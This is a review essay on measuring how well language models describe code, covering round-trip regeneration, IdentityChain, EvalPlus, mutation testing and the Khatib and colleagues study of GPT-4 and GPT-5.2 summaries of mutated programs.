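Allamanis and colleagues used the same model to describe the code and to regenerate it, so that they wouldn't blame one model for another's mistakes. A model that is good at coding will still write bad code if it has to work from another model's poor descriptions. A model may also misread another's descriptions for reasons that have little to do with the ability of either. Using one model for both tasks rewards models that are good at both.

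These are good reasons if the aim is to give each model an overall score. They are less convincing if the aim is to compare descriptions, because a model that is bad at writing code will get a low score even if its descriptions are good.

In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found signs of this when they tested two small models on MBPP+, a set of 378 basic Python problems with extended tests. The first column of results shows how often each model wrote correct code from the benchmark's own text. For the other two columns, each model described the reference solutions, and GPT-4 or a person wrote code from those descriptions.

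| Describer | Its own code from the benchmark's text | GPT-4's code from its descriptions | People's code from its descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-GPT4-CL, 7 billion parameters | 62.4% | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| WizardCoder-GPT4-DS, 6.7 billion | 70.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 wrote more correct programs from each model's descriptions than that model wrote from human text. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are better at describing code than writing it.

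The human results are rough because people regenerated only 30 programs for each model. The 86.7% is 26 out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The GPT-4 results may be slightly too high, since the researchers left out problems for which GPT-4 produced no runnable code. They also didn't test GPT-4 without a description, so some of its successes may have come from memory or good guesses.

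In a separate test, the two small models each described programs they had written and then regenerated the code themselves. The new program matched the old one 65.6% of the time for the first model and 69.7% for the second. Both are about nine points lower than when GPT-4 regenerated the code. The comparison is only approximate because the starting programs were different, but it suggests that some good descriptions fail because the regenerator is weak.

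A strong regenerator can instead compensate for a bad description by filling in what it leaves out, as GPT-4o-mini may have done in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues. Measuring lift, which subtracts the pass rate without a description, would help. This is simpler with a single regenerator, because the baseline is the same for every describer and subtracting it can't change their order. When each model regenerates its own code, the baselines differ and the order can change, as it did for Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S*.

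More recent work separates the two roles. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) scores an existing description, whoever wrote it, by giving it to an independent regenerator. Few collections of code and descriptions include unit tests, so SONAR generates test inputs automatically. The correctness score is the share of these inputs on which the original and regenerated programs give the same output, so an error that affects only a few inputs lowers the score only slightly. SONAR also gives the regenerator the function's name and doesn't subtract a baseline from the correctness score.

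Dristi and Dwyer also measure how well a description avoids implementation details. They have several regenerators write programs from the description, with instructions to keep any such details, and then compare the programs. If the programs are alike, the description probably dictated how to write the code. A line-by-line paraphrase, which can get full marks on HumanEvalExplain, would do badly on this measure. Across all four of their quality scores, the results agreed with reference annotations 90% of the time.

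### Repeating the round trip

A model that understands its own descriptions should be able to translate back and forth between code and text without changing what the program does. Min, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a method called IdentityChain. The model writes a program from a human docstring, describes that program, writes a new program from the description, and so on for up to five round trips.

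They call a model self-consistent on a problem if every description and program in the chain has the same meaning as the first program. The first program doesn't have to be correct, but the model must preserve any bugs in it. Strong self-consistency also requires the first program to do what the human-written docstring describes.

There is no automatic way to check directly whether a description matches a program, so Min and colleagues compare the outputs of successive programs on every test, including error messages. Comparing only passes and failures would miss cases where two programs fail the same test in different ways. After the first step, they also replace the function's name with `func` so that the model can't use it as a clue.

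These are the results for three OpenAI models on 163 HumanEval problems with extended tests:

| Model | First program correct | Same behaviour after one round trip | Same behaviour after five | Correct at first and unchanged after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.0% | 81.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.3% | 40.5% |

GPT-4 solved only five more problems than GPT-3.5 at first, but 45 more of its programs survived a round trip. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the most correct programs but was less consistent than GPT-4. Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency differs from accuracy.

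This does not necessarily contradict the 0.96 correlation that Allamanis and colleagues found, because the two methods start from different code. Round-trip correctness starts from a correct program that a person wrote, while IdentityChain starts from whatever the model wrote, so a model gets credit for faithfully reproducing its own wrong program.

The large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also depends on the benchmark. On 257 problems from MBPP, 88.7% of GPT-4's programs and 86.4% of GPT-3.5's still passed their tests after one round trip. MBPP has about three tests per problem, compared with more than 16 in the HumanEval version, so its tests may miss more of the changes.

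Min and colleagues also compared the test outputs after one round trip with people's judgements of whether each of GPT-3.5's descriptions matched the program it described. The correlation was 0.46. On the 117 problems where GPT-3.5's first program was correct, the correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for BLEU and 0.38 for BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words.

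The round trip was the best automatic measure tested, but it often disagreed with human judges. Part of the disagreement may come from the grading rule. The judges rejected any description with a wrong sample output, even if the rest was right, and models often made this mistake. A model regenerating the code can ignore the wrong sample and still write a correct program.

In the failed chains, models often described what a program does when a condition is true and left out what it does otherwise. They also tended to ignore data types. But IdentityChain has no description-free baseline, so its scores don't measure how much the descriptions contributed.

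### A round trip without words

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) removes the description. Its benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses four lossless compression methods. The simplest is run-length encoding, which stores `aaab` as three `a`s and one `b`.

The model gets the code for compressing or decompressing and has to work out the result without running it. In half of the tasks, it gets only the code for the opposite direction and must work out how to reverse it. Each of the 250 inputs has four tasks. An answer must match the correct one exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimal numbers.

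Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, the strongest, compressed 57.6% of the inputs correctly with run-length encoding when given five attempts at each. None of the models compressed any input correctly with Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more common characters. Extra training on step-by-step records of the programs running raised QwQ-32B's run-length score to 80% but left its Huffman score at zero. Asking models to criticise and revise their own answers helped in the first round and very little after that.

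Unlike in the other two methods, an ambiguous description can't cause a failure here. But these results are weak evidence of how well models describe code. A model could explain run-length encoding perfectly and still fail, because compressing a few hundred characters by hand takes many small steps, and one miscount makes the answer wrong.

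## Can the unit tests detect a small change in behaviour?

A unit test can reveal a change to a program only if it uses a distinguishing input, one for which the original and changed programs give different results. Suppose a describer is given the changed program but leaves the change out of its description, and the regenerator then writes the original program. The round trip will still pass unless the tests include at least one distinguishing input.

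One of the bugs that Muennighoff and colleagues planted for HumanEvalFix is a good example. The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. With shorter variable names, the correct version is:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i != j:
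                distance = abs(a - b)
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
    return False
```

The faulty version leaves out `abs`, the function that makes negative differences positive. The loops compare each pair in both orders, so for 1.0 and 2.0 the faulty version calculates −1 and 1. At least one of the two differences is always zero or negative, so the faulty version returns True for every list of two or more numbers if the threshold is positive.

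The first input below is one of the two sample calls in the function's docstring, and the second is a shortened version of the other. The last column shows a different change, which replaces `<` with `<=`.

| Numbers | Threshold | Correct version | Without `abs` | With `<=` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.5 | False | True | False |
| 2.8, 3.0, 4.0 | 0.3 | True | True | True |
| 1.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | False | True | True |

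Tests that expect True for a positive threshold would not detect the missing `abs`, however many there were, but one that expects False would if its list had at least two numbers. The `<=` version is much harder to detect because it differs from the correct one only when the closest two numbers are exactly the threshold apart, which is not the case in either sample call.

HumanEval's tests detect every planted bug by design, but nothing guarantees that they would detect some other small change.

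### EvalPlus

HumanEval's tests also miss mistakes that models make on their own. In one problem, the function must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The function passed all of HumanEval's tests but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

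Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found this mistake with EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each problem, EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and prompts it for difficult new ones, which produces about 30 seed inputs. Getting thousands of inputs from ChatGPT would be slow and expensive, so an ordinary program makes the rest by randomly changing the seeds.

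Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation because the changes depend on the type of data. A number goes up or down by 1; a list loses, repeats or gains an item; and a string loses or repeats a section. Valid new inputs are added to the pool and can be changed again. The target is 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour.

EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same input and counts any difference in their outputs as an error, so nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. This is fair only if the function is meant to handle the input, so the researchers wrote conditions such as `n > 0` for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them.

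Steps of 1 are good for finding mistakes at boundaries between whole numbers. One step from a seed of 17 reaches 18, the only whole number on which `age >= 18` and `age > 18` disagree. But steps of 1 alone could never turn the first sample call for `has_close_elements` into an input that detects `<=`, because the gaps between the list's numbers would stay whole and the threshold would always end in .5. EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs, which gives it a better chance of producing such an input.

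The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval by the same count. (Four problems that check more than 100 random inputs each raise the HumanEval average, which is 7.3 without those checks.) Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both versions, and almost every score fell. These are some of the pass@1 results:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
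| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |

The extra tests also changed the ranking. Phind-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on HumanEval but 3.7 points ahead on HumanEval+.

EvalPlus strengthens the tests but doesn't change the task, so a HumanEval+ score still doesn't measure how well a model describes code. But researchers can use the extra tests in a round trip, as Min and colleagues did with IdentityChain.

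The project also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions checks whether a date is valid, and includes these lines:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so without brackets around the two conditions on `day`, the function rejects the 31st of every month. None of HumanEval's tests exposed the error. If a round trip started from this code, a describer could wrongly say that the function accepts all valid dates, and the regenerated program would still pass the original tests.

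### Mutation testing

Software engineers have a standard way to measure how well tests detect small changes. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, such as `<=` instead of `<`. Each copy is a mutant. (In EvalPlus's type-aware mutation, by contrast, the test inputs change and the program stays the same.) A test catches, or "kills", a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch:

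mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test can catch it. In `has_close_elements`, changing `i != j` to `i < j` produces one. The function then compares each pair in only one order, but `abs` makes the distance the same in both orders. In the version without `abs`, the same change can alter the result. For the list 3.0, 1.0 and a threshold of 0.5, it changes the output from True to False.

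Whether a mutant is equivalent can also depend on which inputs count as valid. For example, `age > 17` is equivalent to `age >= 18` if ages are whole numbers, but not if an age can be 17.5.

An equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original code, so in a round trip it can't show whether a describer detected a change in behaviour. Researchers should leave such mutants out, but no general procedure can identify them all. A surviving mutant may be equivalent, or the tests may be too weak to detect it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes tests that researchers refined, by hand where necessary, until the tests covered nearly all of the code. The average mutation score was still 86.1%, partly because some surviving mutants were equivalent or had effects that no test could detect.

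Liu and colleagues used mutants to help cut HumanEval+ down to a smaller set that runs faster. They kept HumanEval's own tests and added as few new ones as they could while still meeting a chosen requirement. One requirement was to run every branch of the code that the full set ran. Another was to catch every mutant that the full set caught, and a third was to catch every wrong program from other models that the full set caught. GPT-4's score shows how much each selection missed:

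| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to run the same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Chosen to do all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The tests chosen to catch mutants worked better than those chosen to run branches, because a test can run a line of code without checking its result. But 11 of GPT-4's programs passed the tests chosen to catch mutants and failed the full set. Tests that catch a program's mutants may therefore miss other mistakes in a regenerated program.

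Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a larger gap. They collected 6,066 faulty Python programs written by five models, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed. Then they picked tests at random from a separate pool, keeping each one that raised the mutation score, until the chosen tests scored as high as the whole pool. On average, these tests included a distinguishing input for only 32.2% of the faults. Tests chosen to cover branches included one for 38.9%. The rates are low partly because the study kept only the faults that were hardest to expose.

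The tests detected only 1–2% of the faults. A model had written both the inputs and the expected outputs, and the expected outputs were often wrong. A round trip can avoid this by running the original program to get the right outputs, so it needs only suitable inputs.

Ordinary mutants also leave out some kinds of change. Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, changed one word at a time in the descriptions of 29 HumanEval+ problems and had GPT-3.5 write code from the altered text. They also had it write several programs from each unaltered description. After they removed redundant mutants, more than 23% of GPT-3.5's mutants survived tests that caught every ordinary mutant. Some of these programs probably differed because of GPT-3.5's coding mistakes rather than the altered word.

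### Tests in real projects

Tests written for real software can miss changes much larger than a swapped comparator. Allamanis and colleagues sampled passages of code from open-source projects, choosing only passages that the projects' tests ran, then deleted each one and ran the tests again. For about 40% of the passages, no test result changed.

Some of those passages may have done only things that a test needn't check, such as writing to a log. Others probably did matter, but the tests never checked their results. The round-trip experiment left all of them out, but the tests still might not detect a small change in the remaining passages. Deleting a whole block often causes a crash, while changing `<` to `<=` may affect only one input.

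Weak tests have also inflated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which coding agents resolve reported problems in real Python projects. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks and checked 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank from first to fifth. *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites another analysis in which 29.6% of the passing patches on the same benchmark behaved incorrectly.

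In one task, agents had to write a patch that passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The correct patch converts the password with `str()`. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used only the password "secret", which was already text. As with the missing `abs`, the patches lacked one function call, and the tests needed a different kind of input to reveal the mistake.

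Yu and colleagues found many of these gaps using mutants written by a language model. They prompted the model to change the correct patch so that it was subtly wrong but still passed the existing tests. Three models then voted on whether each mutant was equivalent to the correct patch. If a non-equivalent mutant passed the tests, they prompted a model to write a test that would reject it. If the vote wrongly labels an equivalent mutant as non-equivalent, the new test could reject correct patches.

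### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict, especially when the text is vague. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function "to detect non-prime numbers". The function could take one number and return True or False, or take a list and return the numbers that aren't prime. Only the first version passes MBPP's tests.

Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, created a version called MBUPP that gives many problems several sets of tests, one for each reasonable reading. A program succeeds if it passes every test in at least one set. It can use any function name, and some sets allow a different input order or output type. The researchers also rewrote the problem texts to make the tasks clearer.

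Each model received only the text, without a function header or sample tests, and a problem counted as solved if any of 25 attempts passed. GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the problems with the original text and tests, 65.9% with only the text rewritten, 78.5% with only the tests changed, and 88.2% with both changes. Many of the apparent failures on MBPP were therefore due to tests that accepted only one reading of the text.

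However, MBUPP rejects some reasonable readings. When a task asks for "camel case", Uniyal and colleagues count `pythonProgram` as an error and `PythonProgram` as correct, although many programmers use the term for the first form.

This is less of a problem in HumanEvalExplain, where the function header usually gives the types and order of the inputs. But a header rarely specifies how to handle an empty list or in what order to return results. If the description omits such a detail, the regenerator has to guess, and more tests make it more likely that a reasonable guess will fail.

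*TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures both kinds of error in tests that coding agents write from a specification. It reports the mutation score and a validity rate, the share of tests that a correct reference program passes. Tests that the reference program fails don't count towards the mutation score, because a test that rejects everything would catch every mutant. But a test can accept the reference program and still reject another correct program. Yu and colleagues checked for this by running their tests on equivalent mutants, and had a model loosen any test that rejected one.

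### Searching for a distinguishing input

If both programs are available, researchers can search directly for an input that makes their outputs differ. Allamanis and Yin (2025) introduced one such method, ProbeGen, in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*. A language model reads both programs and writes inputs that might produce different results. Both programs run on those inputs, and the model uses the outputs to choose new inputs. The search stops when the outputs differ or the model reaches its call limit, which was 21 per comparison in the main experiment.

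The model only has to supply an input, because running the programs shows whether their outputs differ. This is easier than writing a unit test, which also requires the correct output.

Allamanis and Yin tested about 10,000 model-written programs for LBPP, a newer set of Python problems. Among the programs that passed the benchmark's unit tests, ProbeGen found important differences from the reference solution in 24.3%. Gemini Flash 2.0 wrote the test inputs and judged whether each difference mattered. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements and found that 77.1% of the differences it had accepted were genuine. Adjusting for this reduces the estimate to 18.7%.

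Without filtering, the figure would have been about 43%, because many differences between programs are irrelevant to the task. Some programs disagreed only when the number of students was negative, and others returned the same items in a different order. Two programs counted how often a string appeared in a text, ignoring case. They disagreed on Greek text because the letter sigma has a different lower-case form at the end of a word, and one program converted the whole text to lower case at once while the other converted each letter separately. This difference hardly matters in a student exercise but could be a serious bug in software for Greek users.

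Generating inputs at random was much less selective. It used only the declared data types to rule out invalid inputs, and it found differences in about 72% of the programs that passed the unit tests, though many of these differences were irrelevant.

ProbeGen is well suited to mutants because the original program is always available. If the original and the mutant give different outputs on one valid input, the mutant isn't equivalent, and researchers can use that input to test the regenerated program. If the search finds no such input, the mutant may be equivalent or the search may have been too short. In the LBPP experiment, 5.9% of the programs that both methods could run failed the unit tests even though ProbeGen reported no important difference. Without the filter this figure was 3.4%, so in some of the misses ProbeGen had found a difference that the filter wrongly removed.

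## Do models' descriptions follow small changes in the code?

A description can reflect a small code change that the unit tests miss, and people can check for this without regenerating any code. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) had models describe programs before and after a small change, then compared the descriptions by hand. GPT-4's descriptions reflected about half of 150 changes to human-written programs, and GPT-5.2's reflected 85%.

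The procedure goes like this:

1. The model gets the original program and the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English."
2. The researchers change one thing in the program by hand, which produces a mutant.
3. The same model describes the mutant in a fresh session, with the same prompt.
4. A person reads the two descriptions and tries to work out what changed. The model succeeds on that mutant if the person can.

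The fresh session stops the model from comparing the two versions. The researchers made three types of mutant. Statement mutants remove, repeat or move a line. Value mutants change a constant or a parameter, and decision mutants change an operator or a comparator.

In one successful case, GPT-4 described two versions of merge sort, which sorts a list by splitting it in two, sorting each part and merging the results. The original function begins with `if len(arr) > 1`, because a list with one item needs no sorting, and the mutant has `> 2`. GPT-4 gave the right number in each description, so the change was easy to find.

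A description can pass this test without explaining what the change does. Another mutant split the list at `len(arr) // 3` instead of `len(arr) // 2`, and GPT-4 called this a mistake. If the rest of the function is an ordinary merge sort, a list of two items splits into an empty list and the same two items, so the function calls itself until Python stops it with an error. The sentence that Khatib and colleagues quote from GPT-4 mentions only the wrong divisor, and that was enough to count as a success.

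### Longer and more complex programs

The first experiment used 12 Python programs, three of each kind in the table, and 27 mutants of each program. GPT-4 wrote the programs, with some manual editing. The multi-threaded programs can run several parts of their code at the same time.

| Kind of program | Changes revealed by GPT-4's descriptions |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
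| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multi-threaded | 17.3% |
| All 324 mutants | 38.9% |

Program length had a similar effect. The median program was 60 lines long where the descriptions revealed the change and 116 lines where they didn't. Complex programs also tend to be longer, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A difference this large between the four kinds would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001) if the 324 mutants were independent, as the test assumes. But they come from only 12 programs, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

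Part of the drop may occur because people and models leave out details when they explain long programs. A plain-English description of 116 lines is unlikely to mention every constant, so the longer the program, the more likely its description is to omit the line that changed.

Omission can't be the whole explanation. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, asked two open models direct questions about 300 Python functions, so the models couldn't choose what to mention. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 predicted the output of 93.5% of the simplest functions and 52.8% of the most complex. Accuracy also fell, from 100% to 75%, on a smaller set of questions about what the code was for, what a variable did or how the function handled an edge case. The most complex functions all came from two harder benchmarks, so something other than complexity may have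 contributed to these drops. Both models are also much weaker than current ones.

Khatib and colleagues found no significant effect of mutation type (p = 0.38) or of the mutation's location in the program (p = 0.89). The result for location is convincing enough, but type may matter in some programs. In the programs with several classes, GPT-4's descriptions revealed 48% of the value mutants, 22% of the decision mutants and 15% of the statement mutants, though each percentage is based on only 27 mutants. In the single-class programs, the descriptions also revealed value mutants more often than the other types. They revealed a much smaller share of value mutants in the multi-threaded programs, which helped to even out the overall rates for the three types.

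### Two ways to miss a change

Some descriptions were too general to reveal the change. One program used Kruskal's algorithm, which connects a set of points using links with the lowest possible total weight. One of its functions follows a chain of parents until it reaches an item that is its own parent, called the root, and returns that item. The mutant replaced `return i` with a bare `return`, so the function returned nothing and the rest of the program broke. For both the original and the mutant, GPT-4 correctly wrote that an item that is its own parent is the root, but it did not mention what the function returned at that point.

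In other cases GPT-4 described the usual behaviour of the code instead of its actual behaviour. A heap is a way of storing items so that the smallest always comes first, and this function looks it up:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]    # the mutant has self.heap[-1]
```

In Python, the index −1 means the last item. For a heap containing 1, 4 and 2, in that order, the original returns 1 and the mutant returns 2. GPT-4 said that the method in both versions "returns the smallest element in the heap".

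GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with a hash map, a data structure that needs more space when it gets too full. The original program measured fullness by the load factor, the number of stored items divided by the capacity. The mutant multiplied the two numbers, but GPT-4 still described the load factor as "size divided by capacity". In merge sort, GPT-4 described a step that increases an index, although the researchers had deleted that line.

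A reader who gets a vague description can still check the code, but one who gets a false description may see no need to. Asking for more detail might fix the omissions but probably wouldn't fix the false statements. Khatib and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, so the success rates don't show how often GPT-4's descriptions were false.

The false statements may come from familiarity with the algorithm or from misleading names. The mutant of `get_min` is still called `get_min`, although that name is now wrong. In another program, a function printed customers' names and wallet balances. Its mutant printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 wrote that the mutant printed wallet balances.

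Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested the effect of names separately by replacing each program's names with those from an unrelated program while keeping its behaviour the same. Models often described what the new names suggested, and neither different prompts nor extra training removed the problem. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. *Context Matters* (2026) cites an earlier study by Haldar and Hockenmaier that also found models relying heavily on function names when summarising code. In the mutants of Khatib and colleagues, the names and the familiar algorithm usually both suggest the original behaviour, so the study can't separate their effects.

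### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on human-written programs

GPT-4 might describe its own programs unusually well, so Khatib and colleagues repeated the experiment with human-written code. They picked 50 programs at random from LBPP, whose creators had checked that the problems did not overlap with existing training datasets. They then made one mutant of each type from every program, and both models described the same programs and mutants.

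| Type of change | Revealed by GPT-4 | Revealed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 mutants | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 scored 49.3% on LBPP, compared with 38.9% in the first experiment. Khatib and colleagues attribute the increase to LBPP being mostly single functions. But GPT-4 scored 76.5% on the single functions it helped write. Those may have been unusually easy for it, either because it helped write them or because they included textbook algorithms like merge sort. LBPP's problems are also meant to be harder than HumanEval's.

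GPT-5.2 missed 22 changes, 12 of which were statement mutants. This may be because a deleted line leaves nothing to describe, so a reader of the description has to infer that a step is missing. A changed constant is still in the code and can be mentioned.

More than 48% of the GPT-5.2 descriptions that revealed the change also described the code as wrong, using words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". This would help a reviewer if the change was a mistake. It also suggests that GPT-5.2 succeeds partly by recognising departures from a standard algorithm. A small change might be harder to catch in code that has no standard version, such as a company's own rule for when an order gets a discount. Khatib and colleagues also found many cases in which both models mentioned the change but still described the function as if it worked as intended.

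The improvement took about 25 months. The version of GPT-4 that Khatib and colleagues used came out in November 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Khatib and colleagues mistakenly date GPT-5.2 to January 2025, which would make the gap only 14 months.

Short programs are also the easiest case. Khatib and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2 on programs with several classes, where GPT-4 had done worst, and they expect it would do less well there than on short programs. The result for short programs is based on 150 mutants, so it has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

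On the other hand, 85.3% may understate what GPT-5.2 can do, because the researchers used only one prompt and it didn't ask for exact conditions or constants. They chose it to reflect how an ordinary developer might ask. *Context Matters* cites work by Sun and colleagues in which more elaborate prompts did not consistently produce better code summaries than a plain one. But that work measured the general quality of the summaries, and a prompt that asked for every comparison and constant might well reduce omissions.

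### Judging descriptions by hand

Two of the researchers independently judged all 324 pairs of descriptions in the first experiment and agreed on 96.6% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance. If both raters had guessed, each marking 39% of the pairs as successes, they would have agreed about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

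κ = (0.966 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) ≈ 0.93

The published agreement between raters is 0.928, which is very high. This shows that the raters applied the rule in the same way, but not that the rule measures the right thing.

Only one of them judged the LBPP descriptions. Khatib and colleagues argue that any bias would affect GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 equally, so the comparison is still fair. That may not be true, because the two models write differently, and a change is easier to find when the description calls it a bug. The paper also doesn't mention hiding the models' names or the changes from the rater. These problems probably can't explain a gap of 36 points, but the exact figure of 85.3% depends on one person's judgement.

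A more basic limitation is that the method needs two descriptions, and a reviewer often has only one. Suppose a model correctly writes that the mutated merge sort runs only on lists with more than two items, but its description of the original leaves out the condition. The rater may not be able to tell that anything changed. Having both descriptions can also make a change easier to notice. "Greater than 2" stands out next to "greater than 1", but a reviewer who sees only the first may not realise that anything is wrong.

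Raters can avoid this problem by grading each description against the code. In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) did this for 20 step-by-step explanations that Codex wrote for four short teaching programs. All four researchers graded the explanations together. They marked an explanation wrong if it had "less than or equal to x" where the code checked for "less than x". They also marked an explanation of an `elif` line, which runs only if the earlier conditions were false, wrong unless it included "otherwise" or something similar.

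Of the 174 lines in the explanations, 117 (67.2%) were correct. Most errors involved comparisons and branches. For example, Codex often explained `speed > 100` as "if speed is less than 100". The errors were concentrated in certain programs, and all five explanations of a currency converter had none.

Nobody had changed these programs, so the mistakes did not come from Codex expecting a more familiar version. Some of GPT-4's false descriptions of mutants may also be errors it would have made on the original code. Checking this would require knowing how often its descriptions of the original programs were wrong, which Khatib and colleagues did not report.

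### The objection to regeneration

Judging hundreds of descriptions by hand is slow. Khatib and colleagues considered automating it by regenerating code from each description and running unit tests, but decided against it. Their mutants often differed from the original by a single comparator or return value, and they thought noise from regenerating the code "could obscure whether the summary itself accurately captured the change".

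They argued this but did not test it. They never had a model regenerate programs from their descriptions, so they could not measure how often the unit tests would have disagreed with the human raters.

They also cite HumanEval, EvalPlus and OctoPack as examples of the method, although only OctoPack regenerates code from a model's description.

### Asking a model to find the mismatch

Researchers can also ask a model whether a given description matches some code, instead of asking it to write one. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, did this with HumanEval problems in six programming languages. They kept the human-written text, mutated the reference solution and asked the model whether the code matched the text completely. The score is the percentage of mutants that the model labelled as mismatches. They generated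 38,018 mutants and used a random sample of 2,400.

| Change to the code | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator, such as `+` to `-` | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Constant, such as 10 to 9 | 20.2 | 83.5 |
| Comparator, such as `<` to `>=` | 25.7 | 81.5 |
| Deleted line | 51.3 | 85.2 |
| Average | 34.0 | 85.1 |

GPT-4's average of 85.1 is far above the 49.3% it reached in the description experiment on LBPP. The scores aren't directly comparable because the programs and the versions of GPT-4 differ, but a gap in this direction makes sense. In the task with the higher score, the model is given text describing what the code should do and only has to find a conflict between the two. A model writing its own description has no such guide and can leave the detail out. A high score at finding conflicts therefore doesn't show that a model's own descriptions will include the change.

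GPT-4 did worst on comparators, even though the example in the table reverses the condition for every input. Most of the decision mutants that Khatib and colleagues show are just as drastic, such as `==` changed to `!=`. Neither study gives separate results for changes like `<` to `<=`, which matter only when the two compared values are equal.

When Li and Shin added one worked example to the prompt, GPT-3.5's average rose from 33 to 85. They conclude that the example greatly improved its performance. But the answer in the example was 2, which is also the right answer for every mutant, so the example may just have made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer 2. The method guards against this by counting only mutants of programs that the model has first accepted as correct, but the paper doesn't make clear whether Li and Shin repeated that check with the new prompt.

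Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, show why it matters how a model judges correct code. They gave five models the correct and faulty versions of the HumanEval functions from OctoPack, together with the human-written text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 2.4% of the faulty functions but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. GPT-4o had the same error rates. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejected 73.2% of the correct functions.

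Across all models and all three benchmarks in the study, 13.2% of the reasons for rejecting correct code were false claims about boundaries, such as that `<` should have been `<=`. Models can therefore miss small differences and also report ones that don't exist. Khatib and colleagues didn't include unchanged programs as a control, so their results don't show how often a rater would find a change between two descriptions of the same code.

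### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment of Khatib and colleagues with models newer than GPT-5.2, which is now a year old. In the closest study, *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write unit tests for Java and Python programs. For each model, they kept 100 programs that passed all of the model's tests. They then edited one line of each program to change its behaviour, and had the model write new tests in a fresh session.

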